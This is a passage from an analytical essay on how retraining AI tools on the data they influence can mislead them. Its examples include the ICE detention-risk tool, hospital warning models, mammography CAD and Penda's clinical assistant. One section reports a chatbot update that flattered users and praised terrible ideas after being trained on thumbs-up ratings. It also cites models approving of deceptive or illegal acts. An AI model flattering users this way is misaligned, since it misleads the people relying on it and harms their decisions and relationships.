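Nobody retrained the network on the 61% answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing or leveled off. It also didn't test whether the effect lasts. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* gives some reason to think habits learned from machines can last. In that experiment, one generation of players learned from machines, and three generations later machine-like play was still more common than in groups without machines. However, those players had learned a good strategy, and people may hold on to a useful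 habit longer than a bias.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem in the face experiment. The first participants were right 63% of the time and the network trained on their answers 66%, even though its bias was about five times theirs. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a similar pattern over 90 rounds of retraining an image classifier on data it had partly labelled itself. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its tendency to answer "dog" too often grew by 0.8 points, while its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because it had more data. One measure of quality can therefore improve while the model gets worse for a particular group of patients.

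### Settling down without being right

Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They worked out when repeated retraining settles in such situations. It does so if:

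ε < γ/β

The three quantities have precise meanings:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data,** limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount.
- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss,** is a minimum for how sharply the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, curves upward around the best model.
- **β, the smoothness of the loss,** is a maximum for how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

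Under this condition, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If β is 2 and γ is 1, the condition requires ε to be below 0.5. With ε at 0.3, one retraining leaves at most 60% of the distance, and five leave at most 8%. With ε at 0.5 or more, the model may never settle.

Traffic forecasts show how that can happen. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast is "busy" and takes it when the forecast is "clear". A forecast of "busy" leaves the road clear, so the retrained model predicts "clear", and the road fills up. Repeated retraining would switch the forecast back and forth forever.

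A model that does settle is the best one for the data it helps to create. Consider a coin with a 70% chance of heads if nobody makes a forecast. Publishing a forecast raises that chance by a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is accurate only because someone published it. A forecast of 83% overstates the resulting chance of heads, which is about 77%, but it has a slightly lower average error because it makes the coin more predictable. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) distinguish learning about people from steering them, and the 83% forecast does some of both.

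*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a medical model that predicts which patients will die can be self-fulfilling. If doctors respond to a high-risk prediction by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the records confirm the prediction. Retraining on those records would raise the model's predicted risk for similar patients.

In a simulation from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), retraining moves a recommendation system away from the truth. The system starts out unbiased, but its decisions make people 20% more or less likely to respond in the predicted way. As retraining continues, it gets better at predicting what people do and worse at estimating their underlying interest. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates level off about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

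Unlike a loan decision, a mark on a scan can't change the fact being predicted, which is whether there is a tumour. It can change only the label that the reader records. Because the model is trained on those labels, retraining can still converge on the wrong answer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the best possible one when the model has little influence on the data. But "best" here means best at predicting the recorded outcome, which for the hospital is the reader's decision.

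A newer result is more encouraging. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that each outcome combines the model's influence with a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, for example, clicks might depend 90% on how prominently the model displays a video and 10% on the video's quality. In the simplest version, retraining follows this rule:

next prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current prediction

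Each round removes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the video's quality, so after 22 rounds about a tenth of the original gap remains. The model ends up ranking videos by quality even though quality had the smaller influence on clicks. Hardt shows that retraining can find the stable signal even if the model's influence is much stronger, as long as the developer limits the size of the predictions. In that case only the ranking is reliable, and the predictions may be too high or too low. A hospital that calls back every woman above a fixed risk score also needs the scores to be accurate.

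The result also depends on the stable signal, which is whatever people contribute independently of the model, including their consistent mistakes. If radiologists working alone overlook a certain kind of small tumour, the model will learn to overlook it too. If radiologists accept every mark the model makes, they contribute nothing, and retraining doesn't change the model's accuracy.

The training signal also has to stay stable, but it may shift as operators work with the model. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants' independent answers moved towards the network's bias as they worked with it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) mathematically analyses a loop in which the generated data and people's preferences both change. When two outputs share all the features that people's preferences depend on, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium,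 so a small disturbance can shift the system to a slightly different mixture and nothing pulls it back.

### The learning rule can decide who gains

The theories so far mostly assume a fixed way of retraining the model and predict where the loop ends. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) varied how the machine learned and found that this changed where the loop ended.

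They ran three experiments with 20 people in each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's position, h, and on a number, m, which the machine chose and the person couldn't see. The machine had its own function to minimise, m²/2 − hm + h², which is lowest when both numbers are zero. Both functions stayed the same across the experiments, and the two goals were neither fully aligned nor directly opposed.

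| How the machine learned | Where play ended up |
|---|---|
| Adjusted m slowly to reduce its cost | Near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its action alone |
| Adjusted m quickly to reduce its cost | Near the outcome expected if the person leads and the machine follows, which was better for the person |
| Estimated how the person responded to it, then chose the best reply | Closer to a point where each side predicts the other correctly, which was better for the person and worse for the machine |
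| Tried small changes in how it reacted to the person, and kept moving in the direction that cut its cost | Near the machine's own best outcome, at the person's expense |

The change in the third row was modest. It was clear in how people responded to the machine, but not in the positions they chose. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also reports that how fast an AI system adapts affects the joint outcome.

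In the last experiment, people did as the researchers asked and found the shortest bar they could, given how the machine behaved, but they still ended up worse off. Each person acted sensibly at every step, so testing the operator alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

These were simple games, and participants could always see how well they were doing, which radiologists can't. But the result matters for any guarantee about updates, since a developer can change how a tool learns without changing its purpose. For example, the developer of a scan reader might start rewarding it for marks that radiologists accept. The tool could then get more of its marks accepted without finding cancer any better, and because radiologists would override it less often, it would look like progress.

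## Deployed systems that were changed in response to their users

Managers of a tool used by US immigration officers changed it partly so that officers would reject its advice less often. The case is similar to the hypothetical scan reader rewarded for marks that radiologists accept. Developers have also revised systems in response to patients' outcomes, users' ratings and how clinicians used a tool, with very different results.

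### Detention advice that officers kept overriding

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it often has to decide whether to detain or release them until their case ends. Since 2013, officers nationwide have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help with this. The officer works through up to 178 questions. The software then adds up points for danger to the public and for the risk that the person will abscond, and rates each risk low, medium or high.

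At first the tool could give four answers: detain, detain but allow release on bond, release under supervision, or leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to explain any departure from the tool's advice in writing.

*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, found that officers overrode the tool in 49,861 of 228,095 cases (21.9%) between July 2012 and December 2013. The tool made no recommendation in 18.4% of cases. If none of the overrides were in that group, officers rejected about 27% of the recommendations it made.

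ICE told the auditors that it had changed the tool in August 2013 and January 2014, and that overrides had fallen to 7.6% between January and August 2014. ICE staff edited the scoring rules by hand rather than retraining a model, but they used the same signal a developer would use to retrain a scan reader on radiologists' decisions. Using records they obtained through a lawsuit, Evans and Koulish show in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that ICE told its field offices the January changes would bring the tool closer to the decisions officers were already making. ICE expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result.

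Suppose ICE encountered someone because of a traffic offence, and the person had one other traffic conviction from the past five years. Under the scoring rules, each offence was worth 2 points. In December 2013, a total of 4 points meant a low risk to the public, and the tool recommended release if the person was also unlikely to abscond. From January 2014, 4 points meant a medium risk, and the tool left the decision to a supervisor.

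Other people benefited. For someone with no criminal record who had lived with close family at the same address for over six months, the flight-risk score fell from −2 to −6. ICE also moved the cut-off for low flight risk from −5 to −2. The tool now recommended release in such a case, which it had previously left to a supervisor.

### Why fewer overrides didn't mean better advice

If a supervisor detained the person with two traffic offences, the decision would count as an override and need a written reason in 2013, but the same decision would not count as an override in 2014, because the tool had given no advice to reject. Reclassifying 143 of every 1,000 cases in this way would explain the whole drop in the override rate from 21.9% to 7.6%, with no change in supervisors' decisions. The figures that ICE gave the auditors don't show how many cases were reclassified.

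Some of the drop happened before the January edits. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examines 1.4 million assessments made with 19 versions of the tool. In the year after the November 2012 election, the share of cases in which officers recorded an objection fell from 30% to just over 15%, although the version in use did not change. Officers may have got used to the tool, or the mix of cases may have shifted. ICE's figure of 21.9% is an average over 17 months, so it probably overstates how often officers were overriding the tool by the end of 2013.

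At least one of the edits looks like a real correction. The law requires ICE to detain most people in a fast-track deportation process called expedited removal, but the tool had been scoring them like everyone else, so officers had to override any recommendation to release them. In August 2013 ICE made "detain" the automatic recommendation in those cases.

The override rate also rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. While another version of the tool was in use unchanged, officers' objections climbed from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on a Monday that September. Before the endorsement, officers had been objecting in about 26% of the cases that the tool rated a low risk to the public. They objected in 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday. These are small daily samples, but a developer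 who treated each objection as a correction would have concluded that the tool had become much worse.

To find out whether the tool was right, ICE needed to know what happened to people afterwards. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that ICE headquarters didn't evaluate how often people absconded after the tool recommended release, or how often judges offered bond to people whom ICE refused to release. ICE replied that it had never meant the tool to predict judges' rulings. It said the tool's main purposes were to make decisions consistent, transparent and aligned with policy, and that some overrides were desirable. This defence is coherent for a tool that applies policy, but weak for one that labels people as low, medium or high risk.

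Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the scoring changes and received none showing that people previously rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. Such evidence is hard to collect, because someone in detention cannot abscond. When an officer detained a person whom the tool would have released, ICE could not learn whether the officer or the tool was right. The hospital has the same difficulty with patients it sends home without a biopsy. But ICE could have checked whether released people with 4 points absconded or committed crimes more often than those with 3.

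A certificate for the model would have exposed the problem only if it required that kind of check. Testing the tool against officers' decisions would have made the 2014 version look like a clear improvement. A certificate for the updating process could have stopped the change when it was proposed, by barring ICE from raising someone's risk level just because officers tend to detain people like them. Certifying the officers would have been less useful, because nobody had established which of their overrides were correct.

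What the 2014 edits did to detention itself is much less clear. They pushed the advice in both directions, and ICE designed them to follow existing decisions. The next big changes had other causes:

| Date | Main change | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Criminal records and family ties both count for more | Officers' overrides, along with ICE's priorities |
| February 2015 | Recent arrival in the US counts as a high flight risk, and the tool stops recommending bond | The Obama administration's new enforcement priorities |
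| June 2017 | The tool stops recommending release | The Trump administration's detention policy |

The 2015 change shows how far a risk score can drift from measuring risk. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points were enough for a "high" rating. Having a lawyer or a pending appeal no longer reduced the score.

### After the tool stopped recommending release

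On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible answers. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), DHS said the change was meant to align ICE's processes with an executive order on border security. ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by about two-thirds. From then on, the tool recommended detention more than nine times out of ten.

The software change was sudden, so *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could compare decisions just before and just after it. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The people ICE was arresting are unlikely to have changed much from one week to the next, so the software probably caused the drop.

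Officers rarely overrode the new advice, though doing so would have let them keep releasing the same people. Hausman found that before the change, officers rejected the tool's advice to release someone well over half the time but almost never rejected its advice to detain someone. After the change, they rejected advice to detain only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's order to release someone.

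An ICE spokesman told Vice that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". This was formally true both before and after the change, yet releases fell by half, so the officers' power to override offers little protection.

The officers may have helped bring about the 2017 change. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that officers in New York began dissenting from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, and that the June edit made official what they were already doing. This makes the two changes harder to distinguish. But if the edit had only recorded existing practice, releases wouldn't have dropped so abruptly when it took effect. Policy is still the better explanation for the 2017 change, and overrides for the one in 2014.

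Testing the officers would have given warning of this years earlier. ICE could have attached "detain" to the files of people with clean records and strong family ties, and counted how many officers objected. Hausman's results suggest that few would have. Automation bias may not be the only reason. ICE officers almost never rejected advice to detain, and Hausman suggests this may be because, unlike judges, they answer to their supervisors, which withdrawing an officer's certificate wouldn't change.

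The team's results would have shown the harm most directly. ICE would have exceeded a limit on the share of low-risk people in detention within weeks, as long as the definition of low risk stayed fixed. A certificate for the updating process would have taken effect even earlier, because ICE would have had to publish and explain the change before using it. Instead, outsiders needed more than six years and a federal lawsuit to get records of how the tool worked, in an effort that began in 2011.

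If the government decided to detain more people, a certificate could make it announce that decision instead of putting it into software whose output officers read as a judgement about risk. Politics and the courts would still have to settle whether the government should detain more people.

It would also need someone to be responsible for it. A June 2024 DHS audit, as summarised by the trade publication HSToday, found that ICE had disbanded the office overseeing the tool in January 2017 and never reassigned its duties. So when ICE removed the release option five months later, no office was in charge of the tool. In the 2023 fiscal year, officers skipped the assessment for a third of the people they detained.

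The 2024 auditors also counted how often ICE released people the tool had recommended detaining. Over two years it released 3% of those people, and officers hadn't properly justified the release in 71% of the cases sampled. This is a reasonable way to look for people released by mistake, but it can't find anyone detained by mistake. A tool that nearly always recommended detention would do very well on this measure.

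### Hospital warnings that erase their own evidence

ICE learned from its officers' decisions. A hospital can avoid that problem by retraining a risk model on patients' outcomes, but only if the model's warnings haven't changed those outcomes. A warning that leads to successful treatment goes into the records as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of deteriorating patients.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) reports a simulation of the consequences of acting on models' predictions, based on about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. The models predicted which patients would die or suffer kidney injury within five days. The researchers assumed that staff acted on some of the warnings and that treatment sometimes worked. They changed the outcomes in the records to match, then trained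 models on the altered records.

They tried three situations:

- **Retraining a model on patients it had helped to treat.** After a single retraining, specificity fell by 9% to 39%.
- **Building a new model after another one was in use.** A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because the kidney model had already changed the patients' outcomes.
- **Running both models at once.** Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

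The second result is a problem for any certificate that covers only one product, because a manufacturer could follow its update plan perfectly and still train on records that a competitor's software had distorted.

The ranges are wide because the damage depends on how often staff follow the warnings and how well the treatment works. A hospital rarely knows either figure in advance.

The earlier example shows how this would unfold over several versions. Of the 170 patients whom the program flagged, 80 would deteriorate without treatment and 20 with it. Suppose similar patients arrive every year, and the program warns about any group whose recorded risk is at least 20%. A year of successful treatment would lower this group's recorded risk from 47% to 12%.

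If the developer retrains only on the latest year's records, version 2 gives no warnings for this group, and 60 more patients deteriorate. Those deteriorations go into the records, so version 3 starts warning again. The program would then help this group only every other year.

Keeping the old records delays the problem without solving it:

| Version | Training records for this group | Recorded risk | Warns staff? |
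|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 of 170 deteriorated | 47% | Yes |
| 2 | 100 of 340 | 29% | Yes |
| 3 | 120 of 510 | 24% | Yes |
| 4 | 140 of 680 | 21% | Yes |
| 5 | 160 of 850 | 19% | No |

Results would be good for four years, so the hospital could become confident that retraining was safe. These numbers are invented, and a real model would also use information about treatment. But the example shows why a short trial of a retraining process might find nothing wrong.

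Errors can also grow when clinicians record a model's mistakes as correct. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam and colleagues simulated clinicians whose trust in a model influenced the labels they recorded. If a model wrongly flags 90 healthy patients and clinicians accept the diagnosis for 30 of them, the records show only 60 false alarms, and the next version learns that patients like the other 30 are ill. The same hospital could also record some correct warnings as mistakes.

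There is still little evidence from real hospitals that retraining a model on records it has altered misleads it. A hospital would struggle to notice the fault, since those are the same records that could reveal it. Doctors' decisions, however, have misled a model in a similar way. In the 1990s, researchers training models on pneumonia records found that asthma seemed to lower a patient's risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A model that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the people in most danger. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models produced rules that people could read.

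Certifying each new version on recent records wouldn't catch this fault and might favor versions that have it, because the version that had learned to ignore treatable patients would match the records best. Counting how many patients deteriorate would eventually catch it, but only after some had been harmed. The best safeguard is in the updating process. The hospital would have to record who received a warning and what staff did about it, and the developer would have to show that a new version still flags the kinds of patients whom earlier warnings had helped.

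### When users rewarded flattery

Developers of consumer chatbots have no test like a biopsy to check replies against, and often there is no correct answer. When someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a brother, the developer can't look up the truth but can easily see whether the person liked the reply.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in late April 2025. Within days, users posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

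*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce replies with higher scores. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI judged that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also made several other changes that each looked helpful alone, but it thought that the combination might have made the model more flattering.

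OpenAI had tested the update before release, in several ways:

- Its standard automated tests looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to it felt that its behaviour was "slightly off".
- No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery.

The company released the update because of the first two results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on the same user approval that had caused it.

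Later research suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one update. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60.

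Users preferred and trusted the flattering replies more, but the replies made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. So the people giving the ratings were poor judges of the harm, and the harm itself made a good rating more likely. A radiologist who accepts a wrong mark may later hear about the missed cancer, but someone whom a chatbot's reply dissuades from apologising may never learn that the apology would have worked.

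Slower effects are harder to measure. Hopkins and colleagues also describe a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. Participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more. But even if the chatbot did cause these effects, a trial that measures whether users like a new version over a few days could not detect them.

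Of the four certificates, one for the model would have stopped this update with the least effort. A developer can write a few hundred stories in which the user has plainly behaved badly, give them to the old and new versions, and count how often each one approves of the behavior. This test needs no users and could run overnight. But it catches only faults that someone has thought to test for, and OpenAI hadn't built such a test into its release decisions.

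The updating process should have caught the problem, since no test covered it. The expert testers had noticed that something seemed off, but the process didn't specify how much their concerns should count against two sets of good results. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good. Certifying the operator makes little sense here, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and nobody can require them to pass a test.

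OpenAI could undo its mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the previous version. People's attachment to a chatbot is harder to reverse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days. They wanted GPT-4o without the withdrawn update, and many had good reasons to like it. Still, a developer that needs to withdraw a harmful model may face opposition from its own users.

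### Clinicians who improved before seeing the advice

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, had a better experience with AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, but the clinician still makes the decision. A green signal means the tool has found no problem, yellow means the clinician may want to look at its comments, and red means it has found a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before going on.

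In an earlier version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to ask for advice. Those who didn't realise they were making a mistake wouldn't ask, so Penda changed the tool to run automatically at set points in the visit and to interrupt only when it found something serious. Penda made this change in response to how people used the tool but, unlike ICE, didn't make the tool agree with its users more often.

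*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

The software alone did not produce these gains. In an early phase of the study, the two groups ended a similar share of visits, about 35% to 40%, with a red signal still showing. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, tracked how each one used the tool and recognised those who used it well. The share fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other, where the software ran silently for comparison. A test of the model alone would have given the same result in both phases, so only a measure of clinicians and model together could show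 that the clinicians weren't yet making good use of the advice in the early phase.

The first signal in each visit reflects what clinicians had written before the tool advised them. In the AI group, the share of visits with a red first signal fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Clinicians seem to have learned what the tool would flag and corrected it beforehand, which is the opposite of the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study reported.

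The improvement may partly reflect clinicians learning to write fuller notes, since the red signals come from the tool and measure whether the notes satisfy it. The independent physicians worked from the same records, so better notes could have improved their ratings too. The study lasted only a few months and didn't take the tool away to see whether the improvement remained. A certificate for the operators would require testing them without the tool, on cases where an independent panel had settled the right answer.

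About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real benefit from the AI would be hard to see in these figures. OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, helped run the study. Penda and the health organisation PATH have since set up a randomised trial to measure the effect on patients.

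Penda's approach could still fail later. If Penda retrained or adjusted the tool to produce fewer red signals because clinicians found them annoying, the share of visits ending in red would fall whether or not care improved. To guard against that, Penda would need to keep sending a sample of visits to outside physicians after every revision and trust their findings over the tool's own count.

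## Does a result for one team hold for other staff, sites and versions?

A certificate based on Penda's results would be of little use to other clinics unless they could expect similar results with different staff, in other places and with later versions. Mammography's long record shows that such expectations can fail. US hospitals adopted an earlier kind of detection software after promising tests, and researchers later measured how radiologists did with it in ordinary practice.

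### Computer-aided detection after approval

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a scan. In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, a CAD system for mammograms. The radiologist was meant to read the mammogram first, then switch on the marks and look again at those spots. The FDA (1998) announced that the device had raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. The FDA based its decision on the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms.

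The FDA estimated that radiologists had overlooked about half of the 20 missed cancers, while the rest had looked benign. Finding eight more would therefore mean catching most of the ten that were overlooked. For that to happen in a clinic, the software has to mark the cancer and the radiologist has to believe the mark. The early studies mostly tested the first step, by counting how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms.

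The Medicare payments helped CAD spread quickly, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Three large US studies compared screening with and without it. NEJM Clinician summarises the study in the middle column.

| | 1998–2002 | 1998–2006 | 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 429,345 | 1.6 million | 625,625 |
| Facilities | 43, of which 7 adopted CAD | 90, of which 25 used CAD | 66 |
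| Specificity | Fell from 90.2% to 87.2% | Fell from 91.9% to 91.4% | 91.4% without CAD, 91.6% with it |
| Sensitivity | Rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, possibly by chance | No change | 87.3% without CAD, 85.3% with it, possibly by chance |

In the first study, biopsies rose by about 20% after facilities adopted CAD, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. In the third, radiologists found 4.1 per 1,000 with or without CAD. In that study, 107 radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in skill between radiologists, but this was a subgroup, and they may have used CAD on harder cases.

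Hospitals kept using CAD software even though the eight extra cancers per hundred had not appeared. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016.

### Why the gain disappeared

One explanation is that radiologists learned to dismiss the marks. Even on an optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist reading 50 mammograms a day would dismiss false marks for about a month before seeing a mark that helped find an extra cancer.

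*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) tested whether radiologists could use computer-aided detection (CAD) to find cancers that screening had missed. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, but the radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the prompts. They were right to ignore most of the 600 or so incorrect prompts, but they would have found more cancers if they had accepted more of the correct ones.

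The three large studies fit this explanation in one respect, which is that the loss of specificity shrank from three percentage points to half a point and then to nothing, as it would if radiologists increasingly ignored the marks. But the software was also changing. Diagnostic Imaging describes a new version of ImageChecker that marked 20% fewer spots. Within the first study, the effect of CAD didn't change significantly over time, and in the third, leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. If radiologists did learn to dismiss the marks, they may have done so quickly.

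Radiologists may also have trusted the software too much where it marked nothing. In a large reader study, they were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. A radiologist can be sceptical of the marks and still take their absence as reassurance.

How the software presented its marks may also have mattered. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports a Dutch experiment in which radiologists detected cancerous masses more accurately when the marks stayed hidden until they asked about a particular spot. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams did better when clinicians saw the AI's advice from the start than when they saw it after a first reading. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing when the advice came after a first reading, which is the order the FDA had described for ImageChecker.

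Defenders of CAD faulted the research. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, they object that only 7% of the first study's mammograms involved CAD and that different radiologists read the mammograms with and without it. A rebuttal by Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, found that CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. Nishikawa told Radiology Today that CAD is hard to evaluate in clinics partly because missed cancers are rare. The first study's researchers estimated that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

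The third study avoided many of these problems because it had far more CAD readings and compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, but it wasn't randomised. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) was a randomised trial of 31,057 women in Britain. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%, so CAD looked like a reasonable substitute for a second reader. This doesn't contradict the American results, because US radiologists mostly worked alone and the question there was whether CAD helped a single reader.

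CAD probably did little to improve detection in ordinary US practice, though nobody has established how much each cause contributed. The timing of the evidence is more worrying for a team certificate. Nishikawa and colleagues still measured a gain in a reader study in 2012, when two of the three large studies of real screening had already found none, so repeating the original kind of test every year would not have exposed the problem.

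### The same software with different readers

Individual results can also differ widely from the average. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms originally read as negative at screening, including 31 from women who later developed an interval cancer. With CAD, they detected 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of the other women, up from 16.9%.

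Seventeen of the 19 radiologists detected more cancers with CAD, but their detection rates rose by anywhere from 11% to 88%. All 19 recalled more women, with increases of 5% to 94%. A hospital that hired one of these radiologists could not have predicted much about that radiologist's results from the average.

Experience often fails to predict who will benefit from computer assistance. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, CAD raised the sensitivity of seven breast specialists by 3.2 points and that of 13 trainees by 2.6 points. In a much larger experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), 140 radiologists did 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's errors mattered more,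 since wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

This could still be consistent with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which experienced radiologists were better at catching wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists may lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, which would leave their overall benefit about the same as anyone else's.

If a hospital tried to find the radiologists who needed the tool by picking the lowest scorers on a first test, the tool would look more useful than it is. Some of those radiologists were just unlucky, and they will tend to score better on a second test with or without AI.

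A certificate meant to cover radiologists in general therefore needs a sample of radiologists as well as a sample of scans. MASAI had sixteen radiologists. Suppose 17% of all radiologists would fail to meet a minimum standard when using a tool. The chance that sixteen chosen at random would all meet it is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%, so even a perfect result from sixteen could rule out only a failure rate above 17%. Ruling out a rate above 10% would take 29 radiologists, all meeting the standard.

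### More accurate versions that make teams worse

A new version can change the result even with the same people in the same hospital. Under the payments in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, an update that made the AI adviser more accurate could still leave teams worse off.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. The old adviser was right 80% of the time, so someone who always accepted its recommendations would break even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn when the adviser was wrong, for example on blue squares.

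The table below shows how two possible updates would perform on 100 objects, and what a worker would earn by keeping the habits that worked perfectly with the old version. The incompatible update is a worst case in which every error is new.

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Correct where the old version was correct | 80 | 80 | 65 |
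| Compatibility score | | 100% | 81% |
| Earnings with old habits | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |

The two updates are equally accurate, and a worker who learned the new pattern could earn $3.40 with either. But until the worker learned it, the incompatible update would wipe out nearly all of their earnings.

The compatibility score in the table is the measure that Bansal and colleagues proposed:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

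They calculated compatibility for models that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained each old model on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000. The new models were better at telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. At the lowest score, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old model had got right.

The experiment with workers has two weaknesses. First, Bansal (2021) explains in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* that the results shown for teams with no update were partly an extrapolation, which assumed that workers had stopped improving by the halfway point. Second, the adviser's errors followed a simple rule. When Bansal made the errors less predictable by letting some fall outside the rule, workers hardly got better over 100 rounds at knowing when to trust the advice. Real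 models' errors often don't follow a simple rule, so some users may have no accurate habits for an update to disrupt.

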